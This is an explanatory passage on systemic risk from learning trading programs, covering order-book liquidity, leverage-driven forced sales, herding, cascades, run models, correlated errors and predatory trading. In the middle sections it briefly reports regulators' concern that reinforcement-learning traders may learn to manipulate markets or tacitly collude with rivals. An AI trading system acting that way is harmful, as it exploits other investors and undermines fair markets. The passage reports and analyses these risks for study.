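# Systemic risk from interacting learning traders: herding, synchronised selling and predatory trading

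## Learning traders and what makes a market fragile

A learning trader is a trading program that changes its behaviour with data or experience. Learning traders create systemic risk because, although each adapts on its own, they may sell together or exploit one another's financial distress, and so turn a small disturbance into a large fall in prices. They share markets with people and with older programs, which follow rules that a person fixed in advance. The damage from joint selling depends on how much selling those markets can absorb. A market is fragile if small shocks tend to cause large price moves or a loss of liquidity. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

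### How a sale moves the price

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of all offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted or withdrawn. More than half of the world's financial markets used one at the time of the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader willing to wait posts a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the best limit orders on the other side. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them.

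Market makers are firms that keep orders in the book both to buy at the bid and to sell at the slightly higher ask. They earn the difference, called the spread, in return for this service and for taking two risks that Gould and colleagues describe. They may end up holding assets they do not want, and they may trade with someone who knows more than they do about an asset's value. Both risks grow in turbulent markets, and a market maker can cancel an order at any time before it is filled.

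Suppose the buy side of the book for some share looks like this, with the lowest ask at $10.02.

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Left after a sale of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.50 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who sells 100 shares receives $10.00 for each and leaves the bid unchanged. A sale of 1,000 shares uses up the buy orders in the first four rows, so the bid drops to $9.50 and the spread widens from 2 cents to 52. Selling another 100 uses up the remaining buy orders, and the next seller must wait for new ones. Price impact is the price change caused by buying or selling a given amount. For the 1,000 shares it is 50 cents on the bid, or 5 per cent, though nothing has happened to the company.

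If the buyers cancel half the shares in every row before a sale of 500, the sale lowers the bid by 50 cents instead of 3. Gould and colleagues use the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 division of liquidity into three properties: tightness (how little it costs to buy and soon sell again), depth (how large an order it takes to move the price by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). A market can look tight, with a spread of 2 cents, and still have very little depth.

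### How trading programs decide

A fixed-rule algorithm does what its programmer wrote down for each situation. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, gives a simple example in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) of a rule that buys if the price has risen by more than 1 per cent over the past ten seconds, on the expectation that it will keep rising.

A firm can keep the buying rule and replace the forecast with a statistical model, which may use a thousand measurements of the order book and recent prices. The AFM found this arrangement at most of the trading firms it studied. The firms regularly re-estimated their models, so the forecasts changed with the data. Such a program counts as a learning trader, though a rather constrained one, because its permitted responses stay as the programmers wrote them.

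A reinforcement-learning trader finds its actions by trial and error. Its programmer supplies a list of possible actions (post a buy order at the fifth-best price, say, or cancel one) and a reward such as profit, and the program comes to favour the actions that have earned the most in similar market conditions. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the policy π, a rule assigning an action to every situation, that maximises

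E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ]

Here Rₜ is the reward at time step t, and the discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by current volatility, the size of recent price swings, so that the program holds less when prices swing widely. This is prudent for one fund, but if many funds design their rewards this way, their programs will tend to sell at the same time when volatility rises.

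The trading firm Hudson River Trading describes on its technical blog how it trained an agent of this type in a simulator of past market days. It benchmarked the agent against a hand-written policy that trades steadily whenever conditions look good.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make trading decisions by reasoning in text. Other software supplies the model with prices, news and notes on earlier trades, and converts its conclusion into an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of perceiving the market, storing experience, reasoning, trading and learning from the outcome, whereas a conventional prediction model outputs only a price or a return. The agent can adapt without retraining because its stored notes change the information it uses for later decisions. Fully autonomous trading by AI agents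 was "not widespread" in April 2026, according to AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026).

High-frequency trading is a technique for processing signals and sending orders extremely fast. A program of any type can use it if its calculations are quick enough, so it is a mistake to list it as another type, as people often do.

### Leverage and forced sales

A thin order book does the most harm when somebody has to sell, and forced sellers are often leveraged, meaning that they hold assets bought with borrowed money. A fund might put up $20 of its own money, borrow $80 and buy $100 of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money, its margin, to make up at least a fifth of the holding. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, to $95, the fund still owes $80 and its own stake shrinks to $15, less than a sixth of the holding. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand that the fund add cash or repay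 part of the loan. A fund with no spare cash must sell $20 of shares to get back to a fifth. A 5 per cent fall in the price has therefore made it sell about 21 per cent of its shares, and it would have to sell more if its own selling pushed the price down further.

A forced sale is one required by a margin call, leverage limit, risk rule or redemption (investors asking for their money back). Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, add other triggers, including stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and laws or charters that oblige an institution to sell the bonds of a company that is restructuring its debt. Forced sellers cannot wait for a better price, so they send market orders and accept whatever prices the order book offers. Their sales also reduce the value of the same shares held by other leveraged funds, some of which may then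 receive margin calls.

### Herding, synchronisation and predatory trading

Suppose fund A receives a margin call and starts to sell a share. A minute later, fund B sells the same share. Fund B's sale has at least three possible explanations.

B may have its own volatility limit, which the morning's price swings breached. In that case, it would have sold at that minute even without seeing A's trades. This is called synchronisation, which means that traders act alike at the same time because they share signals, models or risk limits, whether or not they observe one another.

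Or B thought the share was cheap and meant to keep it, but dropped that opinion because it took the selling as a sign that others knew something. This is herding, in which traders follow other traders instead of their own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) use the same test in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. An investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others decided, but doesn't once she finds that they have stayed out (or the reverse).

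Or B may have worked out that A was in trouble and had much more to sell. B then sold first, at $10.00, planning to buy back after A's remaining sales pushed the price down. This is predatory trading, which means trading ahead of or alongside another trader's forced sale or purchase to profit from the price move it causes. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish it from ordinary price manipulation because the predator profits from the price impact of the prey's trades, not its own.

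The order book shows the same two sales a minute apart whether the cause is herding, synchronised selling or predatory trading. Only predatory trading also involves a later repurchase, but a repurchase doesn't prove predation, because a trader may buy back for innocent reasons.

Bikhchandani and Sharma call synchronised trading "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, since investors who face similar problems with similar information should make similar decisions. Their example is a rise in interest rates that makes shares less attractive to everyone. Their view fits trading on true public news, but it fits much less well when investors sell because of a shared risk limit or an error in a widely used model, since the price then falls further than any news warrants.

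Herding, synchronised selling and predatory trading can all happen without explicit coordination, meaning messages between the traders, an agreement, or an intention to act together. A cartel requires at least an agreement on a price or a quota, and its members refrain from undercutting one another because the group earns more that way. Sellers in a falling market have no such agreement, and each would do better if the others stopped selling. Predators do intend to profit from somebody else's distress, but they need no understanding with other predators. If the predator is a reinforcement-learning program, that intention may be no more than an instruction to maximise profit. The AFM sees no reason to assume in advance that such a program will not learn to manipulate a market if manipulation is profitable.

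Tacit collusion lies somewhere in between. Learning programs may discover by themselves how to coordinate with rivals for a higher joint profit, a possibility the AFM takes from the research literature. The outcome would resemble that of a cartel, but without any agreement.

A rumour can set off joint trading. In April 2025 a false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of large American companies swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM cites the episode as a case of trading models reacting together to an unverified source. That is plausible, but people also read the post, and the AFM does not break down who traded.

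### Safe alone, unsafe in a crowd

The official definition of systemic risk comes from the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written for the G20 governments after the banking crisis. Under this definition, a risk is systemic if damage to some or all of the financial system could interrupt financial services and seriously hurt the wider economy. A collapse in asset prices therefore qualifies only if it interrupts some financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they cut their lending. By that standard, the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, is better evidence of fragility than of systemic harm.

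The same paper observes that every institution has an incentive to manage its own risks, but not necessarily the effect of its risk-taking on the system. Reducing its own risk can even increase the risk to the system. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), by Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues, studies this conflict among banks, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are two assets, and each independently loses 12 per cent of its value with probability 0.1, loses 8 per cent with probability 0.1, and otherwise loses nothing. A bank fails if it loses 10 per cent or more. If each of two banks holds a different asset, each fails with probability 10 per cent, and both fail together with probability 1 per cent. If both banks instead split their money equally between the assets, a bank fails only when one asset loses 12 per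 cent and the other at least 8, which has a probability of 3 per cent. Each bank is much less likely to fail, but because the banks now hold identical portfolios, they always fail together, so the probability of losing both rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

Diversification need not have this effect. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* (2019) points out that an investor can often choose among several equally diversified portfolios, some of which overlap less with what other investors hold.

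Trading programs that each work well alone can together exhaust the buy orders in a market. A program might sell 100 shares whenever it reaches its risk limit. Its designer tests it against past prices, where its own sale is too small to matter, and it performs as intended. In the full order book above, it would get $10.00 a share. If eleven firms ran the same program and sold together, they would use up all the buy orders, the last firm would get $9.50 a share, and a twelfth would find no buyer. Testing each program separately would not reveal this, because each test takes the price as given. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the same worry about AI agents in *Agents of change* (2026), saying that they could amplify volatility in times of stress if they respond similarly to the same triggers.

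### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can show that joint selling or predation follows from stated assumptions, and how the effect grows with leverage or shrinks with liquidity. It doesn't show whether real traders satisfy those assumptions. Agent-based models simulate individual traders and compute the market outcome from their interaction. They can include more varied traders than the equations can, and researchers can rerun the same market with one feature changed, which is impossible with a real crash.

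In both of these, the researcher decides how the traders behave. In experiments with reinforcement-learning and language-model traders, researchers don't set the behaviour in advance but record what the programs do. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), for example, is meant to let central banks watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible in the market the experimenters built, and under what conditions it appears there.

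Good trading records from real markets can establish who sold, when, and how far the price moved, but it is harder to tell why traders sold. Bikhchandani and Sharma thought it might be impossible to distinguish herding from a common response to news, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised empirical studies for simply looking for clusters of trades and labelling them herding. Orders also do not reveal whether the programs that sent them had learned anything, so researchers depend on surveys in which firms report which algorithms they use. But these surveys do not show how the algorithms interact in the market, a limit the AFM acknowledged in its study of Dutch trading firms.

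## Theory: how shared signals and shared limits produce joint selling

Economists developed most of the theory of joint selling with human investors in mind. It applies fairly easily to trading programs, because the models assume only a trader with some information and a goal or a limit. Traders may sell together because they learn from earlier sales, try to avoid being among the last to sell, face similar limits, or make the same mistake.

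### Copying earlier traders

An information cascade begins when a trader does best to ignore her own information and copy earlier traders. Abhijit Banerjee published the idea in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work and starts from a simple model, which a share sale can illustrate.

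Owners of a share decide one after another whether to sell at a fixed price or hold. The share is equally likely to be good, in which case they should hold, or bad, in which case they should sell. Each owner receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees what earlier owners did but not their signals.

Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so her sale reveals that it was bad. Bob sells if his signal is also bad. If it is good, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he sells and Carol then gets a good signal. She knows that Ann's signal was bad and that Bob's probably was. If the share is bad, the chance of two sales followed by a good signal for Carol is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.18. If the share is good, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.14. The probability that the share is bad is therefore 57 per cent, so Carol sells despite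 her good signal. She would also have sold with a bad one, so the next owner learns nothing from her sale and faces the same choice she did, as does every owner after that.

In this way, hundreds of owners can sell because of two signals, one of which may have been good. With these numbers, owners of a good share end up in a selling cascade about a quarter of the time. If they could see one another's signals, a long enough line of them would almost certainly reach the right decision. Cascades are also easy to break, since a modest piece of public news can outweigh the little information they rest on.

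All this depends on the fixed price. In a stock market, Ann's and Bob's sales would lower the price before Carol decided. Suppose the share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, and market makers quote its expected value given the trades so far. Two sales that reveal bad signals lower the price from 50 cents to about 16. Carol's good signal makes the share worth 30 cents to her, so she buys. The price already reflects whatever she could learn from earlier trades, so she trades only on her own signal.

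Avery and Zemsky's *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998) showed that price adjustment prevents herding if traders have private information about only the effect of a shock on the asset's value. Herding arises when traders are also unsure whether a shock has occurred. This herding need not distort prices, but it can if the quality of other traders' information is uncertain too. Park and Sabourian's *Herding in financial markets* (2019) attributes herding to information that makes extreme values seem more likely than moderate ones. In their model, herding makes prices more volatile and reduces liquidity.

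Trading costs can produce a different kind of cascade, in which nobody trades. As trades reveal information, a trader's remaining private information may become worth less than the cost of trading on it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1998 model by In Ho Lee in which trading resumes when one trader receives an extreme signal and acts on it. Others then trade on information they had not yet used, and the price jumps. Cascades of buying or selling can also continue even as prices move if the asset is illiquid, since different owners may value such an asset very differently.

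Cascades are therefore a rather weak explanation for a crash in large, heavily traded shares. A program trained on other people's orders could learn to copy them, but in a liquid market the price would often have moved already.

### Runs and thresholds

Selling can also spread when traders learn nothing from each other's sales, provided that those sales make it dangerous to keep holding the asset. This is a case of strategic complementarity, in which an action becomes more attractive to each trader as more of the others take it. Selling often becomes less attractive as others sell, because each sale lowers the price. It becomes a complement only if the last holders suffer an extra penalty, such as a margin call or being left in a fund that has run out of cash.

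*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a standard model of this kind. Each trader either stays or runs, which means selling or withdrawing funding. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and brings in b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ, which measures the system's resilience.

Suppose c is 2, b is 5 and θ is 0.6, so that a crisis requires 60 per cent of traders to run. If everyone expects the others to stay, staying earns 3 and they all stay. If everyone expects a run, staying loses 2 and they all run. Either expectation is self-fulfilling for any θ between 0 and 1, so the model cannot predict which outcome will occur.

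A global game removes this ambiguity by giving each trader a slightly different, noisy signal of θ. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the method in 1998 to study attacks on currencies. Traders run if their signal falls below some cut-off. Consider a trader whose signal is exactly at the cut-off. She has no idea whether most other signals are above or below hers, so she treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that fewer than θ run is then θ itself, and staying earns her 5θ − 2 on average. At the cut-off she must be indifferent between running and staying, which gives

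θ* = c/b = 0.4

There is a crisis if resilience is below 0.4 and none if it is above. At 0.6, where either outcome was possible before, there is now no crisis.

Danielsson and Uthemann ask what changes if some traders are AI systems, starting with better information. More precise private signals leave the threshold at 0.4 but make the share of traders who run change more sharply around it. If the noise is spread evenly over a range of 0.2, about 15 per cent of traders run needlessly when resilience is 0.45, and 65 per cent run when it is 0.35. With a range of 0.02, the shares are zero and 100 per cent. Better signals therefore prevent some needless selling in a sound market but make the run more complete in a weak one.

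Speed moves the threshold itself. Suppose people who try to run succeed only with probability p, and otherwise end up like those who stayed, whereas programs always succeed. If programs make up a share µ of traders, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all traders are human and 0.3 when half are programs. A market with a resilience of 0.25 survives when all traders are human but fails when half are programs.

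The threshold rises because more of the traders who try to leave succeed. Danielsson and Uthemann instead attribute the rise to preemption, the urge to get out before everyone else. Early sellers do get better prices in real markets, but the paper's equations leave preemption out, since everyone decides once and a successful run pays zero however many others run.

Common data could do more harm. Suppose all traders also see a public signal, such as a widely used risk forecast. Each knows that the others have seen it, so it helps predict their behaviour as well as the state of the market. Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that if the public signal is precise enough compared with the private ones, the two self-fulfilling outcomes can return. Trading programs that never communicate could then all sell and bring down a market that would otherwise have survived.

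Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to push markets in this direction, since firms buy data from the same few vendors and tend to adopt whichever model designs have worked best. But they also expect AI to make private signals more precise, which pulls the other way because the outcome depends on the ratio of shared to private signal precision. They do not estimate this ratio. Whether common data brings back self-fulfilling runs therefore depends on how much of the information a firm gets from AI also reaches its competitors, which the model does not determine.

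### Leverage limits

A shared leverage limit can also synchronise sales. The fund in the earlier example has put up 20 and borrowed 80. Its leverage, which is its assets divided by its own stake, is 5, and it follows a rule to keep leverage at that level.

Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, financed by 80 of debt and its own stake of 20, and its assets may not exceed five times its stake. If prices fall by 1 per cent, its assets are worth 99 and its stake shrinks to 19. That stake supports assets of only 95, so the fund sells 4. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.02 per cent, the sale causes a further fall of 0.08 per cent, which forces another, smaller sale, and so on. If ten identical funds hold the same assets, they sell 40 between them in the first round and lower the price by another 0.8 per cent.

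| Price fall, per cent | One fund | Ten funds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 1 | 1 |
| After first sales | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| After second sales | 0.0064 | 0.64 |
| After third sales | 0.0005 | 0.512 |
| Total, all rounds | 1.09 | 5 |

The amplification multiplier is the final price move divided by the initial shock. If each round is r times the size of the one before, the rounds add up to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

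With one fund, r is 0.08 and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.08), or about 1.09. With ten funds, r is 0.8 and the multiplier is 5. With twelve, r is 0.96 and the multiplier is 25. With thirteen, r is greater than 1, so each round is larger than the last and the sum grows without limit.

The formula assumes that a fund always responds as if it still held 100, but a fund that has been selling holds less and so has less to sell. Recalculating each round with the ten funds' reduced holdings gives a total fall of about 3.8 per cent instead of 5. But the formula also assumes constant price impact. If buyers cancel their orders as the price drops, later sales will push the price down more than earlier sales of the same size.

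The danger depends on how much leveraged money would have to leave the same asset at the same time, compared with what the other traders there can absorb, rather than on the number of funds as such. If ten funds with the same leverage held ten unrelated assets, each with its own buyers, the multiplier in each market would be about 1.09.

### Shared errors

A market price can be fairly accurate even if most traders are not, because their errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less when they are correlated.

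Suppose N traders each misjudge an asset's value by an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of their average error is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[N s² + N(N − 1) c s²] / N² = s² [1 + (N − 1)c] / N

The average error of M fully independent traders would have variance s²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent traders:

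M = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

For 1,000 traders and a correlation of 0.5, M is 1,000/500.5, or about two, as if 500 traders copied one model and 500 copied another, with the two models making unrelated mistakes. Adding more traders barely raises M, because it can never exceed 1/c. Even with a correlation of 0.05, M is only about 20 for 1,000 traders.

The same correlation makes mistaken orders add up. If every trader trades in proportion to its error, the combined mistaken order is typically about 22 times larger with a correlation of 0.5 than with independent errors. Half the time the combined mistake will be to buy, which pushes the price too high and may lead to a later fall.

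The formula assumes that all traders are equally accurate and trade equal amounts. It also concerns errors, which are much harder to observe than trades. Similar orders alone do not show that c is high, because two programs that are both right will also trade alike. For language models, researchers have to measure c in experiments.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a related result for a group of AI agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms adapt. In the worst cases, the average harm per agent stays above a minimum that does not fall as the group grows, because every agent is exposed to a fault in the shared model. The agents can also respond to one another, which multiplies the harm by a factor that grows as each defers more to its peers. If deference itself rises under stress, the agents can fail together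 even without a shared fault. The numbers are illustrative, so the result shows how concentration on one model could matter but not how much it matters now.

### A model in which AI use spreads

So far, the number of similar traders has been fixed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, include a model in which institutions choose whether to adopt AI, and the coupling r between rounds of selling depends on how many do:

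r = φρβ / λ′, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − r)

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ is the weight of a common error in their signals. The feedback strength β measures how strongly price moves caused by AI trading feed back into the AI signals, for instance when programs retrain on prices that similar programs have moved. λ′ is price impact, with a small adjustment for the number of institutions.

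More adoption, more correlated signals and stronger feedback all raise the multiplier, but by how much depends almost entirely on the values chosen. An earlier version of the paper, posted in April 2026, set ρ at 0.6 and β at 0.3 and gave multipliers between 1.18 and 1.54. The November version uses illustrative values, not fitted to data, of 0.15 for ρ and 0.2 for β. With these values, the multiplier is only about 1.06 even under universal adoption.

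The result depends mostly on feedback, β. If β is zero, r is zero and the multiplier is exactly 1, however many institutions use AI and however similar their signals are. But β is also the number with the weakest support. The April version estimated it at about 0.28 from how a series depends on its own past values, and acknowledged that this method does not separate feedback from ordinary learning and common news.

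The formula oddly puts price impact in the denominator, so a deeper market, where trades move prices less, has a larger multiplier. If φ is 0.5, ρ is 0.6, β is 0.3 and price impact is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.22, and halving price impact raises it to 1.56. In the leverage example, by contrast, halving price impact would cut the ten funds' multiplier from 5 to about 1.7. The model holds the overall aggressiveness of trading fixed, so it is hard to defend the formula by supposing that programs place bigger orders in deep markets. In the April version's own simulation, price impact rises when prices become volatile, which is a more familiar pattern.

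Meng and Chen's model needs separate assumptions to explain why AI adoption snowballs. Higher profits cannot explain it, because institutions that use AI earn less on average than those that don't once common errors and feedback are present. Meng and Chen therefore add a career penalty for managers who depart from what their peers do. This penalty discourages adoption until more than half of institutions use AI, and encourages it after that. They also assume that people who rely on AI lose some of their own forecasting skill, which makes giving up AI less attractive. Both assumptions are plausible, but they make the model better at describing how an AI-dominated market might persist than how one would arise.

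Any feedback in which each round is a constant fraction r of the previous one has a total effect of 1/(1 − r) times the first round. This can include forced sales by leveraged funds that use no AI, so the formula is not evidence for the model either.

Meng and Chen also looked for signs of common trading in American fund filings. They compared funds whose advisers disclose AI use with funds whose advisers do not, during three periods of market stress: March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025. Sales overlapped more in the first group, by 1.6, 4.1 and 3.3 percentage points, but all three estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. Returns in that group moved together slightly less, but this difference was also within the margin of error. Disclosure is a poor measure of use because a firm may use AI without mentioning it, and the filings do not show whether any two firms use the same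 model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence for or against the theory.

### When similar trading steadies prices

Similarity between traders magnifies their response to a price fall, whether they sell or buy. Suppose the ten funds had no debt and plenty of cash, and each bought 4 units for every 1 per cent that the price fell below their shared estimate of its value. Then r would be −0.8 and the multiplier would be 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, so a shock of 1 per cent would end as a fall of about 0.56 per cent. These funds are just as alike as the leveraged ones, but they make the market safer for as long as their estimate is right and their cash lasts.

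If the estimate is wrong, the funds hold the price at the wrong level, and they may all correct it on the same day. Diverse opinions protect against this, because some traders buy what others sell. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that firms using AI lose this protection if they converge on similar data and methods. But diverse opinions help little if the traders all have the same leverage limit, because a fund that thinks a share is cheap must still sell it when its lender demands repayment.

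The same funds can steady a market on most days and destabilise it on a few. A leveraged fund with some room below its limit can buy after a small fall in prices. After a large fall, it reaches the limit and has to sell, so the coupling changes from negative to positive just when there are fewest buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a similar pattern from AI, with lower day-to-day volatility and more extreme crises. This is their judgement rather than a result of their model, in which traders decide only once and there is no price. A market whose traders hold similar leveraged positions could still produce this pattern, and years of calm trading would then be little evidence of how the market would cope with a large shock.

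## Theory: how traders profit from another trader's forced sale

In the models of joint selling, forced sellers harm one another without meaning to. Other traders can also harm them on purpose, because anyone who knows a fund must sell also knows the price is about to fall.

### Selling first and buying back

Suppose a share trades at 100. Selling a unit lowers the price by 1, and buying one raises it by 1. A distressed fund has to sell 10 units. If it sells alone, the price falls steadily to 90 and the fund gets 95 per unit on average, or 950 in all.

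Now suppose a predator knows about the sale and sells 5 units first, using shares that it owns or has borrowed.

| Step | Price moves | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Predator sells 5 | 100 to 95 | Predator receives 487.50 |
| Fund sells 10 | 95 to 85 | Fund receives 900 |
| Predator buys 5 | 85 to 90 | Predator pays 437.50 |

The predator gains the 50 that the fund loses. The price still ends at 90, but it first falls to 85. This temporary extra fall is called overshooting, and it can trigger another trader's margin call.

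Each unit the predator sells before the fund earns it 10, because the fund's sale lowers the price by 10 before the predator buys back. Selling 10 units first would earn 100. If the predator is too slow to sell first and instead sells 10 units alongside the fund at the same pace, it earns only 50, and the price falls as low as 80.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen build their model around the slower case, in which predator and prey sell together. Large traders such as hedge funds share a market with long-term investors, who buy more as the price falls but do not try to forecast it. All the large traders learn at the same moment which of them are in distress. In practice, the bank that lent the money often knows first. A fund seeking an emergency loan may have to reveal its position to firms that could exploit it.

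In their main example, a distressed trader and a predator each hold 8 shares, priced at 116, which both expect to be worth 140 in the end. The predator wants to own 10 shares, the most it can hold, but it first sells all 8 while the distressed trader sells. Their selling lowers the price to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, and the price recovers to 110. The predator keeps selling even below 110 because it sells its last share for about 101 and can replace it for 100.50.

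The distressed trader's 8 shares are worth 928 at the market price. Selling them in secret would raise 896, but selling them while the predator also sells raises only 864. A risk manager who estimates the cost of selling from ordinary days would expect to lose 32 but would lose 64.

The result depends on the large traders having limited capital. If they could buy without limit, they would push the price up to 140 and keep it there. The result also depends on selling in sequence, which lets a predator sell as the price falls. If an exchange halts trading and then fills all orders at a single price, predators in the model stop selling. A lone predator still refuses to buy in the auction, however, so some overshooting remains.

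### How distress spreads

In the model, a trader must sell everything if its wealth falls below a set level. The more traders that are expected to fail, the more wealth each of the others needs to survive, because there will be more forced sales and fewer predators left to compete for the shares.

Suppose fund A can survive if traders expect at most one failure, fund B if they expect at most two, and fund C if they expect at most three. Funds D, E and F start out safe, but D then takes a large loss on an unrelated investment and has to sell. What happens next depends on expectations, which are self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only D to fail, the predators sell briefly, then buy, and only D fails. If everyone expects A, B and C to fail as well, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further, and all four fail.

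If E takes a similar loss on the same day, the only possible outcome is that A, B and C fail too. The first two failures bring down A, A's failure then brings down B, and B's brings down C. The distress can also spread to other markets, because a failing fund sells everything it holds and predators can sell alongside it in each asset.

Predatory traders may even cause the distress they profit from. Suppose a fund has assets of 100, funded by 78 of debt and 22 of its own money, and must keep its assets below five times its own money. It reaches that limit if the price falls by 2.5 per cent, so traders who can push the price down by 3 per cent can make it sell. *Predatory Short Selling* (Brunnermeier, 2014) studies a version in which traders borrow and sell a bank's own shares until its short-term creditors force it to sell its investments cheaply. A bank fairly close to its leverage limit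 may or may not survive, depending on what the short sellers expect of one another. A bank even closer to the limit is certain to fail, and the range in which failure is certain widens if the short sellers coordinate.

### Why the number of predators matters

A lone predator can wait until the distressed trader has finished selling before it buys back. When there are several predators, each wants to buy back before the others push the price up, so they start buying while the forced sale is still going on, and the price overshoots less.

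In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price overshoots less when the same shares and buying capacity are divided among more traders. With two predators and one distressed trader, the price falls from 116 to 110 and recovers to about 113.3. With 18 predators and nine distressed traders, it falls only about 0.3 below its final level. Even with infinitely many predators, though, distressed traders get less than they would in a secret sale, because the price drops sooner and they sell most of their shares near the bottom.

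Healthy traders do not prey on a distressed trader if they have enough spare capacity to buy. When one trader is in distress and two are healthy, the two prey on it only if each trader started with at least half of its maximum position. With ten healthy traders, the threshold rises to nine tenths. Below the threshold, the healthy traders compete to buy immediately, and the price never overshoots.

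However, the same model implies that traders will not keep enough capacity free to prevent predation. Idle money earns nothing in normal times, so holding it is profitable only if crises occasionally offer cheap shares. With 11 traders and a 5 per cent chance that one of them fails, each would fill 99.5 per cent of its capacity if the size of a failing trader's position becomes known to the market, well above the 90 per cent at which predation begins.

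Predators would earn more if they all agreed to wait until the victim had finished selling, because together they would act like a single predator. In the model, they can't sustain such an agreement because they don't see one another's trades. If they did, fear of retaliation might sustain tacit collusion. Having many predators therefore offers protection only as long as they compete.

### Why predation might be rare

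Markets are liquid most of the time, even though traders can profit greatly from another trader's forced sale. *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) starts from an earlier finding that American shares had only 14 months of low market-wide liquidity between 1962 and 1999. It proposes that large traders who deal with one another repeatedly have a reason not to exploit a forced sale, because they may later be forced to sell themselves.

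In their model, price impact has two parts. Permanent impact depends on how much the large traders have sold in total. Temporary impact depends on how fast they are selling, and disappears when they stop. A predator and its victim race each other to sell, and the predator then buys back before the victim's deadline. Trading this fast costs both of them money, so the predator gains only between half and four fifths of what the victim loses. Two traders who are equally likely to be in distress would therefore both be better off if neither preyed on the other. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, by contrast, the predator gains everything the victim loses, so an agreement not to prey on each other would save the two traders nothing overall.

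Suppose preying earns 50 and costs the victim 100, and each of two traders has a 10 per cent chance of a forced sale in any period. A trader who preys today earns 50 but can never again count on the other's restraint. With these numbers, the paper's formula implies that restraint pays for any trader who values next period's profit at about 90 per cent or more of the same profit today.

That calculation assumes all forced sales are the same size. The gain from preying grows with the square of the sale, so a sale three times as large offers 450 instead of 50. The value of future restraint stays the same, because it depends on the size of typical future sales. The traders therefore do best if they refrain from preying on sales up to some threshold size, accept predation on larger ones without retaliating, and return to restraint afterwards. As a result, liquidity is good for long periods but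 fails during the largest forced sales. If sale sizes follow a normal distribution and restraint is only just sustainable, the threshold is 1.37 standard deviations, so about one forced sale in six is open to predation.

Traders who meet in several markets can more easily refrain from preying on each other, because a predator risks retaliation in all of them. But if this restraint breaks down, it does so in every market at once. Restraint also requires the traders to face similar risks of distress. Otherwise, the safer trader gives up more by holding back than it gains from the other's restraint. When forced sales are infrequent, the safer trader's chance of distress must be at least a half to four fifths of the other's, depending on the market.

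Carlin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a newspaper report on Citigroup, which sold 11 billion euros of European government bonds within minutes in August 2004. Rivals said the bank bought some back more cheaply within the hour, and complained that it had broken "an unspoken agreement" not to flood the market. Their complaint suggests that traders do practise some restraint, but the report does not identify a forced seller, so the example fits the model only loosely.

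### When others help the seller

Some sellers announce their trades in advance, which is called sunshine trading. This would be a mistake if every large trader were a predator, but *Sunshine trading and financial market equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) gives two reasons why it may work. Buyers normally demand a discount on a large sale because the seller may know something bad about the asset, and an announcement can show that the sale isn't based on such information. It also gives buyers time to gather. In the paper's model, announcing usually lowers the seller's costs but may help or hurt other traders.

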